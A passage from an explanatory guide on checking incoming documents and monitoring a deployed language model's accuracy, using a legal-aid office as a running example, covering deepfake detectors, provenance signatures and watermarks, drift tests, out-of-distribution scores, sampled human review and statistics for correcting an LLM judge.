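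| | Average AUROC of open-source detectors, original tests | Same detectors, 2024 material | Accuracy of the best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues report that the AUROC of open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their detailed results imply about 41% for video. These percentages understate the loss because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The detectors had lost nearly all their ability to tell real from fake.

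There is good evidence that a change in the material caused part of the loss. Two of the video detectors were 21.3 percentage points less accurate on clips that seemed to come from newer generators such as OpenAI's Sora. Fine-tuning the detectors on some of the 2024 material shrank the gap to 5.4 points. But background music, which is easy to add to a recording, made even the fine-tuned audio detectors miss many more fakes.

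The results probably understate how well detectors would perform on everyday files, because people tended to submit material they couldn't judge themselves. The audio figure for commercial detectors may be too high, since the researchers sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake. The researchers suggest that human analysts would reach at least 90% accuracy, but they inferred this from how often their own labelers agreed and did not test it.

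The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common fakes are. About 63% of the images in this material were fake, and 99% of the images that the best commercial detector flagged were fake. If only 1% of images were fake and the detector's error rates stayed the same, a little over a third of its flags would be correct.

More recent work reports similar results. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarizes tests in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors, and audits in which commercial tools performed poorly on real political deepfakes. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) estimate that the company's own detectors might be more than 95% accurate, but only on files that come from known generators and that nobody has modified to fool the detectors. They cite research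 in which attacks cut the share of deepfakes that some detectors caught to below 30%. They also warn that people will put more trust in a better detector, including when it misses a fake.

Synthetic images can fool experts as well. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* describes a 2025 study in which 17 radiologists looked at synthetic chest X-rays. They reportedly identified 41% of the synthetic images without prompting and 75% once they knew some were present. The 41% may instead be the share of radiologists who noticed anything wrong, since 7 out of 17 is also 41%. Either way, the radiologists did much better once they knew to look, and in routine work nobody would tell them that synthetic images were present.

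Making synthetic chest X-rays no longer requires specialist software. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers used general-purpose image models from OpenAI and Google to produce X-rays showing particular diseases, in some cases from a text description alone.

People are unreliable at spotting generated text. In *Confidence without consensus?*, reviewers of urology abstracts recognized AI authorship about half the time. Their confidence did not match their accuracy, and they rarely agreed on which abstracts were machine-written, so a second reviewer would not have helped much.

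### Watermarks and signed records

Instead of looking for signs of forgery, an organization can ask senders to attach evidence of where a file came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Microsoft co-founded. A camera or program that follows it works in three steps:

1. It writes a record, called a manifest, of how it made or edited the file.
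2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and adds it to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key.

The recipient's software then checks that the signer is on a list of trusted signers and that the hash still matches the file. If both checks pass, the file has not changed since someone with the signer's key signed it. But the signer may have lied. If the landlord signs a demand for rent the tenant has already paid, the signature proves only that the demand came from him.

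A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive some edits that would break a signature. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a common method for text, in which the model favors words from a secret "green" list that changes with the preceding words. Suppose half of all words are green at each point. A 200-word text without a watermark should contain about 100 green words, give or take 7, so a text that length with 140 almost certainly came from the watermarked model. In a 20-word text, the same proportion is weak evidence, because it means 14 green words when chance would give 10, give or take 2.2. Rewording the text can remove the pattern by replacing green words with others.

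Young and colleagues also examine fingerprints, codes that stay similar when someone crops or compresses an image. Software can compare them with a database of known files. The three methods prove different things:

| Method | What a match shows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Signed C2PA manifest | Someone with the signer's key attached this record to this exact file | Anyone can strip the manifest, and a thief can sign with a stolen key |
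| Hidden watermark | The file probably passed through a system that adds this watermark | Editing can remove it, and a forger can add it to a genuine file |
| Fingerprint | The file resembles one in a database | Different files can match, and edits can prevent a match |

Attackers can exploit these signals to discredit genuine photos or make generated images look genuine. They can make a trivial edit to a genuine photo with an AI tool, which then truthfully records that AI modified the image. A viewer who sees only the label "AI" may dismiss the whole photo. Attackers can also screenshot a generated image to discard its original manifest, then sign the screenshot as a camera photo with a stolen key. Signatures made on ordinary computers are less reliable because the owner can tamper with the signing software.

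Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from the three methods. Only 20 allowed high confidence. In each of these, either the file had a valid manifest or its watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. They recommend that public tools show only such results and leave weaker signals to forensic experts. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and so has an interest in its adoption, but the report openly discusses the standard's weaknesses. The researchers expect sophisticated attackers, such as states, to be able to defeat all three methods.

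Most files have no manifest yet, and Young and colleagues expect most checks to find no provenance information until C2PA is more widespread. Many models that people run on their own computers add no watermark either. Among text files, C2PA covers only formats that can hold a manifest, such as PDFs and Office documents, so a plain text message can't have one.

A missing signature is useful evidence of forgery only if genuine documents usually have one. Suppose 2% of the court letters that reach the office are forged, and no forger can produce a valid signature. If the court signs 5% of its letters, an unsigned letter has a 2.1% chance of being forged, barely above the original 2%. If the court signs 95%, the chance rises to 29%. So the office could gain more by persuading the court to sign every notice than by buying a better detector.

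### Corroboration and shared sources

A valid signature can't show that a claim is true, but other sources can provide evidence. How much they add depends on whether they are independent. The calculation uses odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a staff officer thinks there is a 10% chance that a bridge is still standing, or odds of 1 to 9. An informant would report it standing 80% of the time if it were, and 20% of the time if it were not, so the likelihood ratio is 4. One such report raises the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. Three independent reports raise them to 64 to 9, or 88%. But if the second and third informants only repeated what the first said, the probability stays at 31%.

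Partial copying also greatly weakens the evidence. If the second and third informants each have a 50% chance of repeating the first without looking, each of their reports has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The odds after all three reports are then 9 to 9, a probability of 50%.

| Reports that the bridge is standing | Probability that it is |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 31% |
| Three, the other two copied from the first | 31% |
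| Three, the other two each copied half the time | 50% |
| Three, all independent | 88% |

Unintended copying can be hard to see. Two laboratory tests on one mislabelled blood sample will give matching results for the wrong patient, so the hospital needs a new sample rather than a third test. Detectors of generated text can share errors too. If the seven detectors in Liang and colleagues' study had erred independently, all seven would have flagged at most about 3 of the 91 essays, but all seven flagged the same 18. Agreement between several detectors is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears.

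The *Deepfake-Eval-2024* labellers traced many items to their origin by using reverse image search, searching the web for quotes, and comparing clips with full-length originals. They then judged whether the source was trustworthy, and marked an item "unknown" if neither its source nor its content showed whether it was authentic. For a written claim, checkers can find out how each source got its information, and look for shared wording or the same unusual mistake across sources, which suggests copying.

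Software should group documents by origin before a language model reads them. The tenant's letter, the agent's email and the caseworker's note would then reach the model as one report of the new date instead of three.

### An order for checking

In a live system, cheap checks should come first, and people should spend their time on claims that could change a decision. The legal-aid office could use this order:

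1. **Find the claims that matter.** Pick out the facts on which the advice depends, such as the hearing date, and note when the office must act.
2. **Check the route and the record.** Software can confirm whether the document came through the court's own system and verify any signature. A valid signature settles who signed the document. A missing one counts against it only if that sender normally signs.
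3. **Compare it with existing records.** The original notice, the court's public calendar and the day of the week may all contradict the letter.
4. **Ask the original source.** A caseworker should call the court on a number from its official website, because a forger may have put their own number on the letter.
5. **Count independent origins.** If the original source can't answer, look for others that did not get the claim from the same document.
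6. **Use detectors to decide what to check first.** An alarm can move a document up the queue, but it shouldn't settle whether a claim is true. A lack of alarms shouldn't settle it either.
7. **Act safely if time runs out.** Mark the claim as unconfirmed, choose advice that protects the client whether it is true or false, and pass the case to a person if no such advice exists.

The order of the checks should depend on the decision. An emergency doctor may have to go straight to the last step, while an investor with a week to decide can trace every source. A news outlet that receives mostly images might run detectors earlier, if it has measured their error rates on its own recent material.

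## Detecting changed inputs when the right answers are unknown

The legal-aid office's test results apply only while new questions resemble the ones it tested. After launch, nobody has time to work out the right answer to every question, but the office can still compare new questions with old ones. When they differ, the office has reason to check whether the advice has become worse, though the difference alone doesn't prove that it has.

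The comparison has five steps:

1. Choose a reference sample. The questions from the office's own test are the best choice, because its measured accuracy describes those questions. They should cover a whole year, or broken boilers will set off an alarm every winter.
2. Turn each text into numbers. Software can compute an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The office can also record simple descriptors, such as the county, the language and the kind of question.
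3. Compare a recent window, such as last week's questions, with the reference. A longer window makes small changes easier to detect but delays the alarm.
4. Set an alarm level. Running the same comparison on past weeks in which nothing important changed shows how much the result normally varies.
5. Inspect what moved, by reading the messages that differ most from the reference and checking which descriptors changed.

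### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test estimates whether two samples differ by more than chance would explain. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several such tests, including maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD starts from the similarity between two embeddings x and y,

κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Software averages this similarity over pairs of different messages and computes

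MMD² = (average within the reference) + (average within the window) − 2 × (average between the two).

If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose they are 0.60, 0.64 and 0.55, which gives an MMD² of 0.14. To test whether 0.14 is large, the software pools all the messages and then, 1,000 times, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes MMD². If 12 of the random splits give 0.14 or more, the p-value is about 1.3%, meaning that a difference this large would be rare if nothing had changed.

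The office can also train a classifier to tell old messages from new ones, using half of the messages for training and the rest for testing. If the test set has equal numbers of old and new messages and nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. If it is right on 118 of 200 test messages, the p-value is below 1%. Staff can also use the classifier to rank messages by how clearly they belong to the new period, and read the highest-ranked ones first.

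Rabanser and colleagues tested these methods on images of digits and everyday objects. They added noise, rotated images or removed part of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change at the 5% level:

| Method | 20 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing an image classifier's output probabilities | 28% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 27% | 43% | 61% | – |
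| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 3% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Changes that affected few images were hard to detect. With 100 new images, the method in the first row detected 64% of changes that affected every image, but 25% of changes that affected a tenth of the images. An office that gets 100 questions a week could therefore easily miss a new kind of case that makes up a tenth of those questions.

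The tests also detected harmless changes. They flagged photographs of familiar objects taken from new angles, which the image classifier recognized as well as before. They also flagged a difference between the training and test sets of a standard collection of handwritten digits. The two sets should have been alike, but the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest separating harmful changes from harmless ones by finding the right answers for the most clearly new examples and checking the model's answers against them. A lawyer at the legal-aid office could do this for twenty messages. The lawyer would learn whether the new kind of message causes errors, but not the overall error rate, because the twenty messages are not typical.

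### Monitoring text in a live system

*Failing Loudly* left text and continuous streams of data for future work. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) has since proposed a test for language-model data that suits samples of very different sizes. It counts how many reference points have another reference point as their nearest neighbor. If 800 reference messages and 200 recent ones come from the same distribution, about 80% of the reference messages should have a reference neighbor. A much higher share means the recent messages lie apart from the reference messages. Exact formulas give the expected count and its spread, so the software doesn't need to shuffle the data. Zakharov and colleagues used the test to spot invented answers and machine-written text, but its value for monitoring a stream of questions is still unproven.

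Microsoft has a protected system for monitoring questions that staff are not allowed to read. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system records 21 descriptors of each request. A language model inside the system judges 17 of them, such as purpose and formality, and ordinary software computes the other four, including length. Only these descriptors leave the system, and software totals them each day. A legal-aid office could use a similar method to monitor clients' messages while keeping them confidential.

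For each descriptor, the software computes a distance d between the shares in live traffic and those in a test set. It then shuffles the test set's shares among the categories many times to find the average distance that random matching would give. The alignment score is

1 − d / (average distance after shuffling),

with a minimum of 0. If d is 0.15 and the shuffled average is 0.50, the score is 0.70. This measures how closely a test set matches live traffic. It is not a p-value, so the office would still need past weeks to decide how large a drop should raise an alarm.

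Microsoft's hand-made test set for creating Excel files scored only 0.284 against a week of traffic in April 2026. Levit and colleagues built a synthetic set to match the statistics of the live traffic, so its score of 0.917 is unsurprising. The difference in quality scores is more informative. On a five-point scale, the assistant's accuracy was 4.29 on the old set and 3.71 on the new one, which suggests the old set had made the assistant look better than it was. However, a language model graded the answers, and the synthetic requests may have been harder or easier than real ones in ways the descriptors did not capture.

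Levit and colleagues also found seven descriptors that reliably predicted users' ratings, including purpose, emotion, formality and word count. Users gave a thumbs-down to 93% of requests that expressed frustration, compared with about 73% of all rated requests. An office with limited time could start with the descriptors that predict complaints, because changes in these are more likely to matter.

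### False alarms from repeated tests

Suppose the office tracks 20 descriptors and tests each one every day at the 5% level. If the tests are independent and nothing has changed, the office would still get at least one false alarm on 64% of days (1 − 0.95²⁰). Over 250 working days, it would get about 250 false alarms spread over 160 days, and staff would probably stop reading them.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. At a level of 0.25% for each of the 20 tests, a false alarm occurs on just under 5% of days, or about 12 days a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5%, the office would have to divide by all 5,000 tests, which gives a level of 0.001%. A test that shuffles the data 1,000 times can't produce a p-value that small; it would need about 100,000 shuffles.

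Stricter levels also miss more real changes. Even so, Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that separate tests with this correction detected changes about as well as one joint test. An office that can accept a few false alarms among real ones could use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the 20 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no more than its rank times 0.25%, and flags the descriptors for that p-value and all those before it. If the tests are independent, the share of each day's flags that are false will average at most 5%, counting days without flags as zero.

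Daily tests also ignore evidence from earlier days, so they are slow to detect a small, lasting change. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up the evidence:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5).

Here zₜ is today's distance from the reference minus its usual average, measured in standard deviations. The office raises an alarm when S passes 4. If daily values are independent and normally distributed, this rule gives a false alarm about once every 340 days. If the distance then rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the alarm comes after about 8 days on average. A daily threshold with the same false-alarm rate would take about 25 days.

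Other sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Suppose 10% of messages are normally in Spanish, and the office wants to know if the share has risen to 20%. The office starts with a score of 1, doubles it for each Spanish message, multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 for each other message, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the share is still 10%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the share was 20% from the start, the score typically reaches 20 after roughly 70 messages. If the change comes later, the score may already have fallen far below 1, which delays the alarm.

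All these calculations assume that messages are independent, but they often arrive in clusters. If a landlord tries to evict a whole building, thirty tenants may write about it in the same week. This is another reason to base the alarm level on past weeks and not only on formulas.

### How well measured shift predicts harm

There are many measures of distance between texts, but the largest test of them on real user prompts raises doubts about how well they predict harm. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) built an evaluation called LENS from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. They used 479,000 first messages classified as English from April 2023 to May 2024, and the models' replies.

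One of Seegmiller and Preum's measures was MAUVE, originally designed to compare machine-written text with human text. It clusters the embeddings of both samples, then measures how far each sample's distribution across the clusters differs from that of various mixtures of the two. A score near 1 means the samples fill the clusters in similar proportions, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap. They also measured perplexity, which is how badly a model trained on one sample predicts the text of the other.

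They divided the prompts in three ways:

- by time, into 12 equal periods
- by user group, according to when people first used the service and how many prompts they sent per day
- by place, into nine regions such as California, Paris and Tokyo

This produced 192 settings, each pairing one set of training prompts with a different set of prompts to answer. The researchers fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3 8B and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5) on 27 training sets, making 81 models. In each setting, a model answered 100 prompts, and so did a matched model, which the researchers had trained on other prompts from the same period, group or place as the test. GPT-4o then chose the better response or declared a tie. The 57,600 comparisons gave these averages:

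| What differed | Settings | MAUVE | Perplexity | Lost to matched model | Tied | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 0.0100 | 44% | 16% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 0.0075 | 87% | 9% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 0.0186 | 88% | 9% | 1% |
| Nothing (random samples) | 72 pairs | 0.96 | 0.0086 | – | – | – |

The 73% in the abstract's "large performance drops (73% average loss)" is the average share of comparisons that a model lost to its matched rival. It doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 73% or that the losing answers were wrong. GPT-4o picked a winner without recording how much better it was, so a slightly less helpful answer counted as a full loss.

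Shift over time caused modest harm. Excluding ties, the older models lost 54% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if both models were equally good. The losses and the measured shift both grew as the gap between training and use lengthened.

Changes with the same measured distance could have very different loss rates. Time and user group had similar MAUVE scores, but models lost about twice as often when the user group changed. The MAUVE score between prompts from Tokyo and California was 0.54, the same as the average for time, yet the model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California prompts. That was still better than the 88% average for places, so distance may help to rank changes of one kind. But an office can't reuse an alarm level that worked for changes over time for a new group of clients.

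The study's design may explain part of the gap. A model trained on the first four periods and its matched model trained on the first eight shared data from the early periods, while the training sets for different user groups and places had no such overlap. The matched models may also have had an unfair advantage, because their training sets excluded the exact test prompts but could include other prompts from the same people, and some frequent users repeatedly sent the same template with small changes. Language may have contributed to the results for place, since one of the Paris prompts in the supposedly English data was in French.

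Seegmiller and Preum used random samples to find the normal range of MAUVE and perplexity, but not of the loss rate. Comparing two models trained on random samples of the same prompts would have shown that range. Without that range, it's hard to tell how much of the 87% comes from the change of users. The figure is surprisingly high for models that share a base model and learned from the same family of OpenAI models, so the comparison is worth repeating with human judges.

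These changes barely affected perplexity, which was slightly lower for user groups than for random samples. (The values are far below 1, the lowest possible perplexity, so the researchers must have rescaled them.) Seegmiller and Preum suggest that pretraining had already made the models familiar with most of the text. This fits the finding in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) that perplexity closely tracks how often a text's phrases occur in a model's pretraining corpus. If rent board questions rose from 10% to 40% of the legal-aid office's work, perplexity might hardly change, because each message would still be in ordinary English.

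LENS tested small models fine-tuned on users' prompts. Its clearest lesson is that organizations doing the same should collect training examples from the people they plan to serve. It provides much less evidence about how a large general-purpose model performs when its users change.

### Scores for single unusual inputs

Comparing windows of messages can't protect the first tenant with a new kind of problem. To catch that tenant's message, the office needs to score each message individually and send the most unusual ones to a caseworker. The score could be perplexity or the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a message's embedding lies from the center of the reference sample, relative to the sample's usual spread. Another option is a nearest-neighbor score, which uses the distance to the most similar reference messages.

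*AP-OOD* (2026) compared these scores with a new method on a small model trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of unusual text from ordinary Pile text:

| Score | 4chan posts | Reports | Covid texts | Clinical text | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
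| Nearest neighbors | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| AP-OOD | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Perplexity did much better here than in LENS, probably because tweets and clinical text contain wording that is rare in the Pile. But a detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors in use. For clinical text, a perplexity threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly misclassified 65% of the other. Both distance scores ranked 4chan posts as less unusual than ordinary text.

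*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) examines two reasons such scores can mislead, the first of which is message length. One score appeared to separate spam from normal text messages very well, with an AUROC of 0.919. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530, so the score had mostly been measuring length. This comparison leaves out messages with no counterpart of similar length, so the lower figure describes a narrower set. A legal-aid office that used such a score might send every long message to a caseworker and miss a short one about an unfamiliar law.

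The second reason is that unusual messages can form a tight cluster. Suppose ordinary letters lie 0 to 10 units from the center of the reference sample, with an average of 6, and a batch of forged letters written from one template all lie 4 units from the center. The forged letters form a separate group, but a distance score would rank them as more normal than most genuine letters. Saghir found this pattern in hateful tweets. A classifier trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.644, while a distance score using the same features had an AUROC of 0.444, which is worse than chance.

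The distance score did work on some tasks, including spam, and most of Saghir's tests used a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters. The office can run a similar check on its own messages by collecting some that staff know to be unusual, matching them with ordinary ones of similar length, and seeing whether the unusual ones score higher.

### Estimating accuracy without the answers

Some methods directly estimate a model's accuracy on new inputs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes one called average thresholded confidence. It needs old questions with known answers, new questions without known answers, and a confidence score for each of the model's answers.

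Suppose a model is right on 90% of the old questions. The office finds the confidence level that 90% of the model's old answers exceed, which might be 0.72. If only 78% of the model's new answers exceed 0.72, its estimated accuracy on the new questions is 78%. The method requires confidence to fall roughly in step with accuracy, but it doesn't require confidence to be well calibrated. In the invented degradation test, confidence hardly fell as accuracy collapsed, so this method would probably have missed most of the drop.

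Garg and colleagues tested the method mainly on image classifiers, but also on a small language model. For product reviews, its estimates were off by 1.6 percentage points on average. For four collections of images, the average error was 4 to 10 points when the images showed familiar types of object, and 7 to 18 points when they showed types missing from the training data. The estimates were least reliable for new kinds of case, which are often the ones that worry an office most.

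They also proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift. The new inputs reveal p(x), but accuracy also depends on p(y|x), which can take many values for the same inputs. Suppose the office's software marks a message as urgent if it mentions a court date. In a test with 1,000 messages, 500 were urgent. A court date appeared in 450 of the urgent messages and 150 of the others, so the software was right about 450 urgent messages and 350 others, or 80% of the total.

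The share of messages that mention a court date then rises from 60% to 78%. Two explanations fit this equally well:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Accuracy now |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases rose from 50% to 80% of the total (label shift) | How often urgent and other messages mention a court date | 86% |
| More messages mention a court date (covariate shift) | The share of urgent cases among messages with a court date, and among those without | 78% |

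The office receives the same mix of messages in both cases, but accuracy rises in one and falls in the other. Analyzing the messages alone can't show which has happened, so the office has to make an assumption or find out the right answers for some of the messages.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating accuracy commonly assume that p(y|x) has not changed. The clinic made the same assumption when it reweighted the developer's test.

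Confidence scores differ in how well they hold up when inputs change. Some developers train a separate model to predict which answers will be right. According to *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026), these predictors learn which kinds of question are easy and do much worse when the mix of questions changes. A simpler score, the average log-probability of the words in the answer, held up better. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated models' confidence on mathematics problems in some languages and tested it in others. Its agreement-based method had an expected calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for word probabilities. A variant that relied on word probabilities did well on familiar data but worse after a shift, because the link between probability and agreement differed between datasets.

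Confidence can also stay high when a model gives almost everyone the same answer. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) therefore combines confidence with a measure of how varied the answers are. The combination was more reliable than confidence alone under distribution shift. If a model that used to give tenants many different deadlines starts giving nearly all of them the same one, "30 days," the office should investigate, even if every answer comes with high confidence.

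### Why input monitors miss concept shift

Tamang and colleagues note in their definition of concept shift that it can occur even when the mix of questions, p(x), stays the same. In that case, the distribution of anything software computes from the inputs also stays the same, including embeddings, MMD, MAUVE and perplexity. If nobody has changed the model or its documents, the distribution of the model's answers and confidence stays the same too.

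Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly, including all of the 15% that are about the notice period for eviction. The legislature then changes the period from 30 to 90 days. Tenants ask the same questions, and the model still answers "30 days" with the same confidence. Its accuracy falls to 75%, but the monitors described above show only ordinary variation. Average thresholded confidence would still estimate 90%. The same can happen when a fact missing from the text changes, such as the unrecorded time of the blood test in the troponin example.

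A monitor may still detect indirect signs of a change in the law. After a well-publicized reform, tenants might start to mention "the new 90-day rule," and the classifier that separates old messages from new ones could rank those messages first. A little-publicized amendment or a court ruling that only lawyers read about might produce no such messages, so the office also needs information from outside its inputs. Someone should follow changes in the law and rerun the staleness test after each one, and lawyers should regularly check a sample of the model's answers.

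## Measuring errors in use from reviewed cases and outcomes

Monitoring inputs can show the legal-aid office that its questions have changed, but someone has to check the answers to learn how often the advice is wrong. The easiest method is to let users report errors.

### What users report

Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel describe in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* how a university hospital in Brussels tried this. The hospital, affiliated with the University of Louvain, added an assistant to its patient records in 2025. Staff use it mainly to find information, summarize notes and draft text, and they can rate and comment on each answer.

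In a hospital's one-month pilot of an assistant, 28 doctors rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%). The hospital then opened the assistant to all its doctors, nurses and students. Over the next five months, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it but left 190 ratings, on fewer than 1% of answers.

Of the 190 ratings, 100 were negative, but this is almost useless for estimating the error rate because nobody knows what the users who left no rating thought. The ratings were also an unreliable way to identify wrong answers. In the pilot, one doctor rated an answer positively while commenting that it had misreported an operation. Another reported a hallucination because the assistant mentioned that colleagues were considering palliative care, which was true but not in the record. Griot and colleagues conclude from the pilot that factual errors were rare, but 47 ratings can't establish this, since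 users report only the errors they notice. They recommend adding random sampling and automated checks.

Users can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a small pilot of a Stanford tool that drafts these summaries. Doctors reported significantly less burnout, but the tool saved them only modest time compared with the reduction in effort they perceived.

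### A random sample and a high-risk sample

The office should have software pick answers for review at random so that the set is typical, and reviewers should not swap out the long or tedious ones. A random sample will contain few of the cases where an error does the most harm, so the office should review an extra sample of those.

Suppose the model answers 2,000 questions in a month, and 100 of them are urgent because the tenant has a court date within a week. Lawyers review 200 random answers, of which 10 happen to be urgent, and then another 50 urgent ones. They find these serious errors:

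| Kind of question | Answers that month | Reviewed | Serious errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 100 | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 1,900 | 190 | 3 | 1.6% |

Dividing the 9 errors by the 250 reviews gives 3.6%, which is too high because urgent questions make up 24% of the reviews but only 5% of the month's answers. Weighting the error rates for urgent and other questions by their shares of the month's answers gives 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1.6% ≈ 2.0%.

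The extra reviews hardly change this overall figure, but they make the estimated error rate for urgent questions much more precise. One error in the 10 urgent answers from the random sample would be consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. Six errors in 60 answers narrow the range to roughly 4% to 20%.

The office can also add cases that look suspicious, such as those that led to a complaint. Emergency departments do this when they review patients who went home and had to be admitted within three days. Such cases help staff find errors to fix, but the office can't use them to estimate the overall error rate unless it weights them correctly, as it did for urgent questions.

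Reviewers need clear instructions on what to check. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) recommends checking individual facts in a medical summary, because overall ratings are subjective and reviewers often disagree on them. For an eviction question, a checklist might include the deadline, the court and the documents the tenant must bring. Reviewers should also not know who wrote each answer. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), two doctors reviewed each text without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written it.

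### How many reviews it takes to notice a change

Suppose serious errors occur in 2% of answers, and the office wants to notice if the rate doubles to 4%. The usual formula for the number of cases to review in each period is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With rates of 2% and 4%, the office needs about 1,140 reviewed cases before the change and another 1,140 after it. At five minutes each, 1,140 reviews take 95 hours.

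| Rise in serious errors | Reviews needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% to 6% | 370 |
| 2% to 10% | 130 |

A small monthly sample is therefore a poor way to detect a rise in rare errors. If the office reviews 100 answers a month and the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the next sample still has a 23% chance of containing no more than the usual two errors. The office needs fewer reviews if it compares the new rate with a fixed limit instead of an earlier sample. To detect a rate of 4% when the limit is 2%, it needs about 480 reviews. It can also pool several months of reviews, but then it will notice the rise later.

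### Combining a model judge with human reviews

A second language model, or judge, can check every answer for much less than lawyers would cost, but it will miss some errors and raise false alarms. Prediction-powered inference uses a random sample of human reviews to correct the judge's rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. The estimate is

judge's error rate on all cases + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on reviewed cases,

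where a verdict is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the judge flags 3% of 10,000 answers. Lawyers review a random 500 and find errors in 5%, while the judge flags 3.4% of the same 500. The estimated error rate for all 10,000 answers is 3% + (5% − 3.4%) = 4.6%.

The same sum can be written as 5% + (3% − 3.4%), where 5% is the lawyers' own figure. The judge flagged 3.4% of the 500 reviewed answers but only 3% of the full 10,000, so the reviewed sample probably had a slightly higher error rate than the full set. The method therefore lowers the lawyers' figure by 0.4 percentage points.

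*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is right on average when the reviewed cases are an independent sample from the same source, whatever the judge's error rate. It also gives a formula for the estimate's precision, which depends on how often the judge and the reviewers disagree. In the example, the lawyers found 25 errors and the judge flagged 17 answers. If 15 answers were on both lists, they disagreed on 12 of the 500, or 2.4%. The standard error is then

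√(0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000 + (0.024 − 0.016²) / 500) ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

With only the lawyers' reviews, it would be about 1.0 points. Without a judge, the lawyers would have to review about 900 answers instead of 500 to match the combined estimate's precision.

A bad judge makes the estimate less precise. If only one answer had been on both lists, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, and the office would do better to ignore the judge. A later version of the method, PPI++, mostly solves this problem by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight between 0 and 1. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that the software estimates this weight from the data, and that the weight is near 0 for a useless judge and near 1 for an accurate one. In the example, a weight of 0.5 would give an estimate of 5% + 0.5 × (3% − 3.4%) = 4.8%.

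PPI++ guarantees that adding the judge won't make the estimate worse, but the guarantee holds only when there are many human reviews. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites a finding that prediction-powered inference can do worse than human reviews alone when there are very few reviews, and its software requires at least 15. For rare errors, 15 is far too low. If 5% of answers are wrong, there is a 46% chance that 15 reviewed answers will include no errors, and the office would then have no examples of what the judge misses.

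### When the correction fails

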